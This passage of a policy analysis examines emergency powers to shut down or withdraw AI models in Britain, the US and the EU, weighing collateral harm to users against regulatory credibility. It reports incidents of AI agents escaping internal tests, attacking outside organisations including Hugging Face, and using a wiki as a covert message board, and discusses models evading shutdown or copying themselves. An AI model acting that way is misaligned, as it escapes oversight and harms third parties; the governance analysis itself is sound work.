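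| Certain organisations' use of a model | Those organisations and their customers | The organisations themselves | Everyone else can still use it |

A government usually needs the developer's help to shut down an AI model, but it can close a data centre without that help. It might therefore close the data centre even when doing so would harm more people than shutting down the model.

### Sobel's last-resort clause

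Sobel proposed the power as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would update Britain's rules for protecting the computer systems behind essential services. Eleven other MPs sponsored the amendment: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent. The text appears in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

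The amendment would not create the power directly. It would let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that they use or deploy. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- something has compromised the security or operation of an important computer network;
- an AI system used or deployed by a data centre caused or contributed to this, whether or not it was acting autonomously;
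- the compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

A risk counts as catastrophic if it has a reasonable likelihood of causing large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. No court has to approve the order first. The minister must report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House.

Closing a major data centre might cause large-scale disruption to essential services, which is one of the harms that the minister's power exists to prevent. Unlike the laws on recalling medical devices and blocking websites, the amendment does not require anyone to weigh that harm. It also does not require the minister to try stopping the AI system before closing the building.

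The amendment would require data centre operators to prepare by installing the equipment needed to carry out an order, keeping a secure channel open for the minister and holding regular emergency exercises. These exercises could reveal, for instance, that an operator could not switch off one customer without switching off the whole floor. But their stated purpose is to ensure that operators can receive an order safely and carry it out, so an exercise could succeed even if the hospitals and banks that use the building had no replacement for it.

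Planning and licensing authorities would also have to take account of government guidance on using their powers to support the scheme. A council might then refuse permission for a new data centre unless the design let the operator isolate its AI systems. Refusing at that stage would disrupt nobody, because the data centre would not yet have customers.

Operators who broke these rules would commit an offence, and the regulations could let the minister close premises or turn off systems when an offence had occurred or seemed imminent. Read literally, this might allow the minister to close a data centre that had missed a drill. But the same passage refers to controlling the risk from an AI emergency, which suggests that Sobel had only emergencies in mind.

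An operator could ask the High Court to change or cancel action taken under these enforcement powers, or to order compensation. The amendment does not expressly provide these remedies for the original shutdown order, although an operator could presumably seek ordinary judicial review. It also does not give the building's other customers a right to be notified. Compensation might make operators more willing to cooperate, but it would only shift the loss to someone else, and a minister who expected the government to pay might hesitate longer.

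### What a shutdown would do to other customers

Suppose the minister closed a large shared data centre in London. Customers with a second copy of their systems running elsewhere might switch to it within minutes and hardly notice. Those with only a backup of their data would have to find new computers and rebuild their services, which could take days. Customers with neither would have to wait for the building to reopen.

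The disruption would then spread to people who had never heard of the data centre. A shop might be unable to take payments because its payment company had lost its servers, or a clinic might be unable to see its appointments. The 2025 cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover gives some idea of how losses spread. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, told the Commons that it had cost the carmaker and its suppliers an estimated £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. An orderly shutdown should do less harm than an attack because the operator could preserve the data and restart the machines, but a data centre may serve hundreds of companies.

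Sobel's amendment could also make the shutdown last longer, because the operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. That requirement is sensible for the AI system that caused the emergency, but in a shared building it could keep unrelated customers offline during the investigation. The regulations could avoid much of this harm by letting the operator reopen the building in stages.

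A wide failure is more likely in Britain because its data centres and its cloud computing market are both concentrated. Most of the data centres are in Greater London, according to Sobel, so customers who had to leave one building might compete for space in a few others nearby. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, said that Amazon and Microsoft had 70 to 80 percent of the cloud market, and pointed to Amazon's outage in October 2025 as evidence of the danger. Lord Leong told the House of Lords that month that the bill would better protect the systems that the most important digital services rely on, according to Parallel Parliament (2025).

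Large cloud companies can move work between buildings, so concentration does not make every shutdown worse. If Amazon lost one data centre, many of its customers might carry on in another. The danger is greater if the minister's order covers an AI system that runs throughout a company's network and the company cannot separate it from the rest of the network.

The bill's rules cover the data centres that would be most disruptive to close. Ministers set the size thresholds to capture those "whose disruption could have the greatest impact", according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). Medium and large data centres that serve outside customers, and very large ones that serve only their owners, would have to manage risks and report to Ofcom. This supervision might prevent some emergencies, and it could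 give the government better information about who depends on each data centre, which a minister would need before deciding whether to close one.

Another amendment in the same Commons debate would have limited the dependence itself, by stopping companies that manage other firms' technology from taking on so many customers in one sector that a single incident could significantly disrupt the economy or daily life. A company already above the limit would have had to reduce its customers, ending contracts if necessary. Such a cap would make shutting down any one supplier less harmful, and so make the threat of a shutdown more believable. But it could leave customers worse off in normal times, because some would have to leave their chosen supplier, which might be more secure than its smaller rivals.

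### The version in the House of Lords

MPs debated Sobel's amendment on 16 June but did not vote on it. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), they voted down three others, on digital sovereignty, hostile foreign states, and sharing information with countries that lack fair trials. The bill then passed to the Lords.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a new version with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding of Winscombe, which appears in the list of amendments in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Whereas Sobel's version places duties only on data centre operators, this one also places them on "AI providers", meaning anyone who deploys an AI system on a substantial scale. Each provider would need its own shutdown equipment, secure channel and drills.

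Placing the shutdown duty on the model's provider rather than the data centre operator could greatly reduce collateral damage. An operator that rents out space may be able to stop a tenant's model only by cutting power to the tenant's machines, which may also be running other services. The provider can stop just the model and leave those services running. It can also stop the model in every building it controls, including buildings abroad that a British minister could not close, though enforcing the duty against a foreign company would be difficult.

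The Lords version also covers more AI systems. Sobel's version applies only if the system that caused the emergency is available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to organisations that provide essential services. It might therefore not cover an unreleased experimental model that escaped from a laboratory and broke into the electricity grid. The Lords version would probably cover such a model, because it includes any AI system "operating from data centres".

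Even so, both versions apply only after something has compromised a network. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, said Sobel's proposal would help if the government believed someone was developing such a system in Britain, according to Computer Weekly. But under the amendment's wording, the minister could not act on that belief alone. The minister would have to wait until the system had contributed to a compromise, and by then closing one building might be too late.

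Clement-Jones's version also specifies punishments. A person who broke the rules on preparation could face a fine, up to two years in prison or both. Fines would let the authorities punish an operator for skipping a drill without closing its building. (When Clement-Jones inserted these penalties, the later cross-references were not updated, so the provisions on notice and court challenges point to the wrong subsections. Parliament would have to correct this.)

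A separate amendment from Clement-Jones would add a step below the emergency shutdown. It would let the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, set safety standards, inspect certain systems, and require providers to fix, restrict or suspend any that fell short of them. The institute could use these powers before a catastrophe, when a system posed a material risk to the networks behind essential activities. The institute would have to consider whether regulation was proportionate, and ministers would have to provide for notice and appeals.

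The institute could, for example, order a provider to turn off a model's ability to control other software but leave its translation and writing functions on. Providers that expected such orders would have a reason to fix problems early. If a provider ignored an order, a minister considering a shutdown would already have technical evidence and a record of refusal.

Kidron proposed intervening even earlier, by requiring the institute's approval before the release of AI products that the bill treats as "relevant digital services". Developers would have to show that their products could not do certain dangerous things, such as evade a shutdown or copy themselves without permission. Refusing approval would not disrupt anyone's existing work, but developers would find it very hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. The institute might therefore have to reject many useful products or accept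 weak evidence.

### Why the government resisted

The Cabinet Office, which leads on AI safety, rejected the shutdown proposals in September. A spokesperson told the BBC that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes the BBC's report, along with a similar objection from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He thought a British switch would do little to protect anyone from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

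Neither of them mentioned disruption to other users. In the earlier formula, the Cabinet Office was arguing that H, the harm a shutdown would prevent, is small, not that C, the harm it would cause the public, is large. Officials may also have worried privately about C. The government says that data centres "underpin almost all economic activity and innovation", a line Sobel quoted to the Commons. But its public explanation does not show that fear of collateral damage blocked the proposal.

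The Cabinet Office's argument is strongest against a power to cut off British access to a foreign model. If criminals abroad were using the model to attack British hospitals, blocking it in Britain would not stop the attackers and might take a useful tool away from the hospitals' defenders. The argument is much weaker when the dangerous system is running in a British data centre, or when a British power company has given an AI system control of its network and the system malfunctions. Stopping the system would then end the immediate danger in Britain. Miotti made a similar point, saying that a country unable to "pull the plug" on threats on its own soil is not truly sovereign over AI.

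Other critics supported emergency powers but thought they would not fix a larger weakness. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported the view that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. Onwurah had given the Commons a recent example, the American order that cut foreigners off from Fable 5. A British minister's emergency powers would not help a company if someone else had already shut off its supplier.

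A country with its own alternatives would also find its shutdown power easier to use, because users could switch to them. But building alternatives takes years, and a domestic model could have the same fault as the one shut down.

### The powers the government preferred

The government opposed a general shutdown power but proposed a narrower one in the same bill. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), dated 4 September, includes the government's proposal for "vendor-related directions". These would let the Secretary of State order an organisation that carries on or supports essential activities to restrict, remove, disable or modify a supplier's product if the organisation's use of it could endanger national security. The text doesn't mention AI, but it covers "goods, services or facilities", which is broad enough to include an AI model.

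Such a direction would apply only to the organisations that received it. The government could tell electricity companies to stop using a particular model to control their equipment, while schools and accountants continued to use it. The direction would have to be necessary and proportionate. If it required an organisation to do something, such as remove a product, it would have to allow a reasonable period. The minister would have to consult the organisation and the supplier first, where practicable, unless this would harm national security.

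These conditions provide for a phase-out much like the one the Pentagon gave itself when it stopped using Claude, but with an explicit proportionality test. A direction could also require steps to reduce its own effects on essential services. However, a direction protects only its recipients from the product. Removing a model from their own computers would achieve little if the danger was that anyone could use it to attack them.

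The government went further on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. It would set out the details later in regulations, after consulting industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a new government clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refused.

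Smith objected that Parliament had little time to examine such a broad power, and that it could slow British access to American models. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI had found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU. Smith pointed out that British companies need the newest models to find and fix security flaws. A developer that found the inspections too burdensome might not offer a model in Britain, so users would lose access without a minister ordering a shutdown.

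The government thus chose inspections, tests and penalties over a general emergency switch. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect these milder steps to work better when backed by a severe power. The threat of a vendor-related direction might be severe enough for a company that sells mainly to British banks and energy suppliers, but it might not be for a foreign company with few British customers.

The bill had its second reading in the Lords on 14 July and went into committee on 1 September, according to the record of its stages in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. By 24 October it had reached what Smith called the last substantive stage for amendments, and a debate was due two days later. The BBC thought the government's opposition made the shutdown proposals unlikely to become law. The Commons, where the government has a majority, would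 also have to agree to any Lords amendments.

### Whether the switch would itself be a danger

A remote shutdown system could be turned against the country that built it. Sobel's amendment, which was before the House in the June debate, would require data centres to have equipment for carrying out a shutdown order. In the same debate, one MP said that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China, which could have disabled their public transport. Other speakers worried about similar switches in energy equipment.

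The two cases differ because the buses' owners had not asked for the switches and a foreign manufacturer might control them. A British minister would control the proposed system, and the amendment requires secure communications. But a hostile government that stole the minister's credentials, or fooled an operator with a forged order, could cause the disruption that the law was meant to prevent. An attacker would gain far more from a switch that closed whole data centres than from one that stopped a single model.

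The amendment leaves the design to regulations, and the government could reduce the risk by not connecting the switch to the internet. A minister might send the order over a secure line to trained staff, who would confirm it by a second route before turning anything off. This would take longer, perhaps minutes or hours, but a forged order would be much less likely to succeed. Regular drills would help staff recognise a genuine order. The delay would matter most if an AI system were rapidly copying itself to other computers, which is the emergency Sobel's supporters fear most.

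### The American AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, prompted a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It provides for three levels of intervention: throttling an AI system, suspending it and shutting it down. The first two are intermediate measures that Sobel's amendment lacks.

Throttling means limiting how much work a system can do, for example by capping the number of requests it answers each hour. It helps when the harm depends on volume. If thousands of AI agents were attacking networks at once, cutting their computing power by 90 percent would give defenders time to respond, and ordinary users would get slower service instead of none. Throttling is almost useless when a single answer could do great harm, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, because a dangerous user may need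 only a few requests.

Temporarily suspending a system would suit a fault that the developer can repair, such as the weak safeguard in Fable 5. Users would lose the service immediately, so a suspension could initially do as much damage as a permanent shutdown. But businesses could plan for the service's return, and the government could restore access first to those who needed it most.

Even with three levels available, a frightened official might go straight to a shutdown because nobody would blame them for being too careful. Requiring officials to choose the least disruptive step that would control the danger would make this harder. But the rule should let them skip steps in an emergency, because a fast-spreading system could do serious harm while they tried throttling first.

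The bill's reported penalties are up to $2 million and $20 million a day, which would come to $730 million and $7.3 billion over a year. The larger sum is comparable to the several billion dollars of revenue that Anthropic said it could lose in 2026 because of its dispute with the Pentagon. Daily penalties put pressure on a company without depriving its users of the service, so the government can threaten them credibly even when the service is essential. But they work slowly, because a company that earned more than $20 million a day from a model might pay for a week while it argued in court. Fines also cannot stop a system that its developer no longer controls.

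### The bill that Anthropic circulated

Anthropic has proposed a much narrower power. A bill it circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, would let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which needed no judge's approval, would probably have failed this test on the evidence made public so far. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule, but so do customers who lost access to a model in the middle of their work.

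A power with such a high threshold could still be credible when the government met that threshold, since preventing a catastrophe is worth even severe disruption. The difficulty is with dangers that are serious but uncertain.

Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of causing 1,000 in harm, and blocking it would cost the public 100. The expected harm is 200, so the public would be better off with the block. A court that required a better than even chance of catastrophe would refuse it, and the company could keep the model running until the expected harm passed 500. The government could act sooner if the court accepted a smaller probability as a "risk", so the power's usefulness depends heavily on how judges interpret that word.

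Requiring the risk to be imminent creates a second difficulty, because evidence that a catastrophe is close may appear only when there is little time left to present it. The developer would also hold much of that evidence. American courts can move quickly, but Anthropic waited 17 days for its first injunction against the Pentagon, about as long as the whole ban on Fable 5 lasted. A judge could shorten the delay by granting a temporary order within hours and holding a full hearing later.

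The high threshold would matter less if the government had other powers it could use below that threshold. An agency that could order urgent tests, restrict a model to approved users or require a better safeguard would seldom need to block a model. Without such powers, a company whose model posed a serious but not catastrophic danger would have little reason to fear government action.

South Korea's emergency shutdown power also requires an imminent threat, but a threat to people's lives or bodies is enough, even if it falls short of a catastrophe. A hospital's AI system that was about to give one patient a lethal dose might qualify. One that was emptying thousands of bank accounts probably would not, unless the theft also put people in physical danger. The authorities would need a different power to stop purely economic harm, even on a very large scale.

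## The EU's steps towards withdrawing an AI model

On 2 August 2026, while legislators in Britain and the United States were debating emergency shutdown powers, the European Commission gained the power to demand that a company withdraw a general-purpose AI model from the EU. The EU's AI Act also gives the Commission several milder powers, so on paper the Act resembles an enforcement pyramid. By early December, the Commission's AI Office had publicly used only the mildest of these powers, a formal request for information.

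### The steps in the Act

The AI Office supervises the companies, called "providers" in the Act, that supply general-purpose models. All providers must document their models and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks, chemical and biological incidents, and loss of control as examples. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

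The main steps appear in the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, RGPD's copy of *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, and the European Commission's text of *Article 93*.

| Step | When the Commission may take it | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | When it needs the information to assess compliance | Supply documents and answers by a deadline |
| Evaluate the model | When that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Give the testers access |
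| Request compliance | When "necessary and appropriate" | Meet the basic duties that apply to all providers |
| Request safeguards | When an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk | Reduce the risk |
| Request restriction, withdrawal or recall | When "necessary and appropriate" | Limit or end the model's availability |

Independent experts may evaluate a model, and the European Commission can ask for the model's source code, according to the Commission's summary of *Article 92*.

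Before any of these steps, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the model's provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers safeguards during this dialogue, the Commission may make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can settle a case by promising to change its behaviour, without a formal finding that it broke the rules.

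The American government reached a similar bargain with Anthropic in June, but only after its order had taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The European procedure allows the same kind of negotiation while customers still have access to the model. This puts less pressure on the company to agree, so the result depends on whether it believes the Commission would go further.

Article 93 doesn't require the Commission to take the steps in order, although Christoph describes the powers as designed to escalate in sequence. The dialogue is optional, and the Commission can request a withdrawal without first requesting safeguards. The explicit condition for requesting safeguards is even the stricter of the two, because an evaluation must first have raised concerns. A company facing withdrawal would argue that the measure was not "necessary" if a safeguard would have been enough, and a court might well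 agree. The loose wording lets the Commission start with one of its stronger measures in an emergency, as Gunningham and Sinclair recommended for imminent and catastrophic harm.

### What happens if a company refuses

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with these measures, although the Act says only that the Commission "may request" them. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission can also fine a company for withholding information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. A company can challenge any of these decisions at the EU's Court of Justice, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* sets out.

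Christoph estimates that 3 percent would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The €15 million figure applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €100 million could be fined 15 percent of that.

Fines do not disrupt users, but they may be too small to make a company withdraw a profitable model. Suppose a developer earns 20 percent of its revenue from a model's European customers. A fine of 3 percent of annual turnover equals about 55 days of that revenue. Setting aside running costs and reputation, if the withdrawal would last longer than that, the developer would lose less by refusing and paying the fine, unless it expected further fines.

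Article 93 gives the Commission no way to block a model if the company refuses to withdraw it. A British court can order internet providers to block a website, but requests under Article 93 go only to the model's provider. The harshest sanction for refusing is therefore a large fine, which should work well against a company with a big European business but less well against a developer with no assets in the EU. Ofcom has had this problem in Britain, where most of the small overseas sites it fined have not paid.

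### High-risk systems

National authorities have a more direct power over high-risk AI systems, such as those schools use to decide admissions. When an authority finds that a system breaks the rules, it tells the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period, according to a copy of the Act hosted by Springlex. If the company doesn't act in time, Article 79 lets the authority itself prohibit, withdraw or recall the system. The deadline gives the company a chance to fix the system before users lose access to it.

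For now, this procedure has few duties to enforce, because in July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover.

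Many national governments were not ready anyway. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point for supervision, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai. The postponement gives governments time to prepare, but it also gives schools, courts and employers more time to start depending on systems that an authority may later want to withdraw, which would make withdrawal harder.

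The AI Office and national authorities also divide enforcement in a way that could cause confusion. The AI Office enforces the rules on banned practices and transparency for systems whose maker also supplies the underlying model, and for systems built into the largest online platforms. National authorities enforce those rules for most other systems. Gardhouse and her colleagues argue that AI agents make this division harder to apply and could delay intervention. For example, if an agent sold by a small French company misbehaves because of a fault in an American model, the French authority may need to wait for the AI Office to deal with the model.

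### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office spent the year before August helping companies prepare, partly through what Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) calls "technical compliance dialogues". Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the Office's approach in that period as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

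The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 providers. Some questions concerned safety and security, and others copyright and transparency. Most recipients had not been in informal contact with the office. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

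Two incidents that summer made the informal approach harder to defend. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. Perez recounts that Hugging Face stopped the agents without knowing where they came from, and that OpenAI took four days to trace the attack to them. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

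Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already in talks with both companies by the end of July. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

The Commission toughened its language in September, after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", but only "in extreme cases and where necessary". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a possible recall in connection with specific incidents.

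By mid-October, the AI Office had sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic as well, because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission might open formal investigations of both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

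There is no public sign that the AI Office has formally evaluated a model, requested a measure or proposed a fine. The EU's cybersecurity agency has been testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since September, which may give the Commission useful evidence. But every step in the Act beyond a request for information is untested.

### Why the Commission has not gone further

The Commission has moved from informal talks to formal requests, as Ayres and Braithwaite would have advised. Four months is a short time to complete a case. Christoph points out that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the EU's rules for very large online platforms taking effect in August 2023, but fined nobody in the first year. Its first fine against X followed a two-year investigation. At that pace, a case opened in December 2026 would end in late 2028, by which time OpenAI and Anthropic will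 probably have replaced the models involved.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during internal tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have disputed this. A fine for an incomplete or misleading answer might be easier to defend, since the Commission would only have to show what the company had left out or misstated.

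The AI Office also has few staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office can't yet hold every model to the rules, because providers of older ones generally have until August 2027 to comply.

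Withdrawing a model would in any case have been a poor response to these incidents. The agents attacked other organisations from inside the companies' own tests, and taking the models away from European customers would not have stopped the testing. In the earlier formula, C would have been large and H close to zero. Better isolation of the test systems would address the danger directly. The Commission could request it as a safeguard only after an evaluation had raised serious concern. Binding commitments might be quicker, because Article 93 does not require an evaluation for them.

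No official is publicly known to have said that the Commission was holding back out of concern for users. Regnier's phrase "in extreme cases" expresses restraint, but it could refer to either the seriousness of the offence or collateral damage. The legal doubts, the small staff and the short time since August are enough to explain why the Commission has gone no further. Fear of disruption would be a more plausible explanation if the Commission found a serious danger in a model already on the market and still did not restrict it.

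The outcome of the first dialogues may affect whether companies take the stronger powers seriously. Christoph warns that if the dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will draw "the obvious conclusion about the office's appetite for confrontation". Published commitments with dates and tests would be more convincing and give the Commission something definite to check.

### Recalling a model that people have downloaded

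Article 93 does not define withdrawal or recall. For ordinary goods, a withdrawal stops further sales, while a recall also takes back goods that customers already have. The distinction is hard to apply to AI models.

Many companies keep their models on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. Withdrawing such a model could have much the same effect as recalling it. Once the provider blocked European customers, every European product that relied on the model would immediately lose access to it, and the customers would have nothing to return.

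Other providers publish their models for download. A provider can remove the file from its website, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's computers. It could ask customers to stop using them, and responsible businesses might, but criminals would not. Some customers will also have trained the model further and built it into their own products, and they might argue that theirs is now a different model.

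Recalling a model that runs on the provider's servers would thus be the most disruptive, but these models are also the easiest to repair. When Amazon found a weakness in Fable 5, Anthropic could fix it for everyone by adding a new classifier. If people have downloaded a model, the provider can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it. The Commission might do more good by acting before a downloadable model is released, when no users have copies.

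Restriction is probably the most useful of the three measures because the Commission can tailor it to the danger. Cornelißen suggests it could mean making certain versions or functions of a model unavailable in the EU. The Commission could also limit a model to approved organisations, as the Commerce Department did with Mythos 5. But Article 93 lists restriction alongside withdrawal and recall, and doesn't require the Commission to prefer it.

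### What the Act does for people who rely on a model

Article 93 sets no notice period and does not expressly require the Commission to compare a model's danger with the disruption that removing it would cause. The words "necessary and appropriate" leave room for that comparison, and a provider could ask the Court of Justice to annul a disproportionate decision. A hospital or software company that used the model would have to rely on the provider to raise its interests. The Act also does not fully settle how a stop should work in practice. Perez found that none of the forty AI instruments he examined gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume.

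Customers therefore have to prepare on their own. Cornelißen advises developers to write software that lets them switch models by changing a setting, and project managers to rehearse switching to a second supplier. A company that follows this advice might lose a model with little trouble. But a small firm may not have the staff to do so, and a replacement model can behave differently even when the software connects to it easily. The Pentagon's users of Claude had reason to worry about such differences.

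The EU could copy protections from laws elsewhere. The American statute on medical devices makes an exception for devices that hospitals cannot safely give up, and Britain's proposed vendor-related directions would allow a reasonable period for removing a product. A rule for AI models could combine these ideas by having the Commission immediately stop a provider from taking on new customers, then set a later date for withdrawing the model from existing ones, with the longest period for essential services that had no substitute.

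Such a timetable would make the threat of withdrawal more believable, like the notice period in the earlier worked example. It would suit a model that gives biased or unreliable answers better than one that helps criminals attack power stations, where each week of notice would prolong a serious danger. For the more dangerous model, the Commission could withdraw general access at once and let essential services keep using it under supervision.

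The Commission may not need to wait for lawmakers to amend the Act. Article 93 does not specify how quickly a provider must comply, so the Commission could include a timetable in its request. It could also negotiate a timetable beforehand as part of a binding commitment. The provider would agree to keep an older model available, or help customers move to another supplier, if the Commission later had to withdraw the current model.

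## Nursing homes, banks and Boeing: what happened when middle steps were added

The European Commission's powers over AI models are too new to show whether milder steps make a company take the threat of withdrawal seriously. In the United States, nursing home regulators, bank regulators and prosecutors of large companies have had such steps for decades. In all three fields, the harshest power was so disruptive or expensive to use that officials had reason to hold back.

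If intermediate measures make the threat of a backstop believable, we would expect officials who gain those measures to use them, and firms that ignore them to face the backstop at least sometimes. Most firms should then obey, and keep obeying. If the measures don't make the threat believable, we would expect the worst offenders to receive small penalties year after year while the backstop stays unused. Because officials don't need to carry out a threat that everyone believes, rare use of the backstop is evidence of a weak threat only when the same firms keep breaking the rules. None of these histories is a controlled experiment, since budgets, inspections and political attitudes changed along with the law.

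### Why regulators seldom expelled nursing homes

Most American nursing homes depend on money from two public insurance programmes, Medicare (mainly for older people) and Medicaid (for people with low incomes). The programmes are supposed to pay only homes that meet federal standards, and state inspectors check whether they do. Until the late 1980s, the federal government could do little to punish a bad home except expel it from the programmes. Expulsion essentially put a home out of business and forced its residents to move.

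*Enforcing Compliance with Federal Standards*, a chapter of a 1986 Institute of Medicine report, found that states rarely ended a nursing home's contract because they did not want to close homes and relocate residents. The federal government recorded 159 expulsions from 1980 to 1984, or about 0.2 percent a year of the country's roughly 15,000 homes. Yet officials in the six states the institute studied said 10 to 15 percent of their homes were chronic offenders, which corrected their faults after one inspection and failed the next.

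The institute recommended four additional powers: fines, bans on new admissions, receivership, and emergency authority to close a home and transfer its residents. A ban on admissions reduces a home's income but lets current residents stay. In a receivership, an outside manager takes control of the home from its owner. The institute also wanted every fine to exceed what the home had saved by breaking the rule, and sanctions to take effect before the home had exhausted its appeals.

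Many states already had some of these powers under their own licensing laws. The median state had eight kinds of sanction available, but 13 states took 85 percent of the roughly 2,000 actions in 1983. States with more kinds of sanction did use sanctions more, but so did states with bigger budgets and special enforcement training. A legislature could therefore add a middle step that regulators didn't use.

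Congress adopted much of the plan in 1987. The new law let regulators fine a home, refuse to pay for new residents, or install a temporary manager. They could also place a monitor in the home, require staff training, or impose a plan of correction. They could still expel a home as a last resort.

### What happened to 63 troubled homes

Regulators had many new tools but at first made little headway with them. *Nursing Homes* (1999), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that inspectors were still citing a quarter of homes for faults that had harmed residents or could cause death or serious injury. One reason was that homes could escape a penalty by correcting their faults during a grace period. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, responded with a policy of immediate sanctions for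 homes that repeatedly harmed residents.

GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2007) tested whether this had worked by following 63 homes in California, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas from fiscal year 2000 through 2005. GAO had originally picked these homes because of their bad records, so they do not represent nursing homes in general. But they are the right homes for judging a backstop, which exists mainly for firms that resist all milder measures.

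| Sanction | Effect on the home | Times it took effect, 2000–2002 | Times it took effect, 2003–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Pays for each day or instance of a violation | 93 | 54 |
| Payment freeze | Receives no public money for new residents until it corrects its faults | 52 | 30 |
| Expulsion | Loses all Medicare and Medicaid income | 1 | 1 |

Regulators did use the middle steps. The share of announced fines against these homes that took effect rose from 32 percent in the late 1990s to 86 percent in 2003–2005. Over the same period, the share of announced expulsions that took effect fell by about 97 percent.

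The homes often improved only briefly. Of the 63, 31 fell out of compliance more than once even after sanctions had taken effect, and 8 of those did so at least seven times. After correcting its faults, a home typically stayed in compliance for 133 days. One Michigan home went through nine periods of violation in six years. Its faults included leaving pressure sores untreated, abusing residents and employing convicted abusers. It repeatedly paid fines and lost payments for new residents, and it was still open in November 2006.

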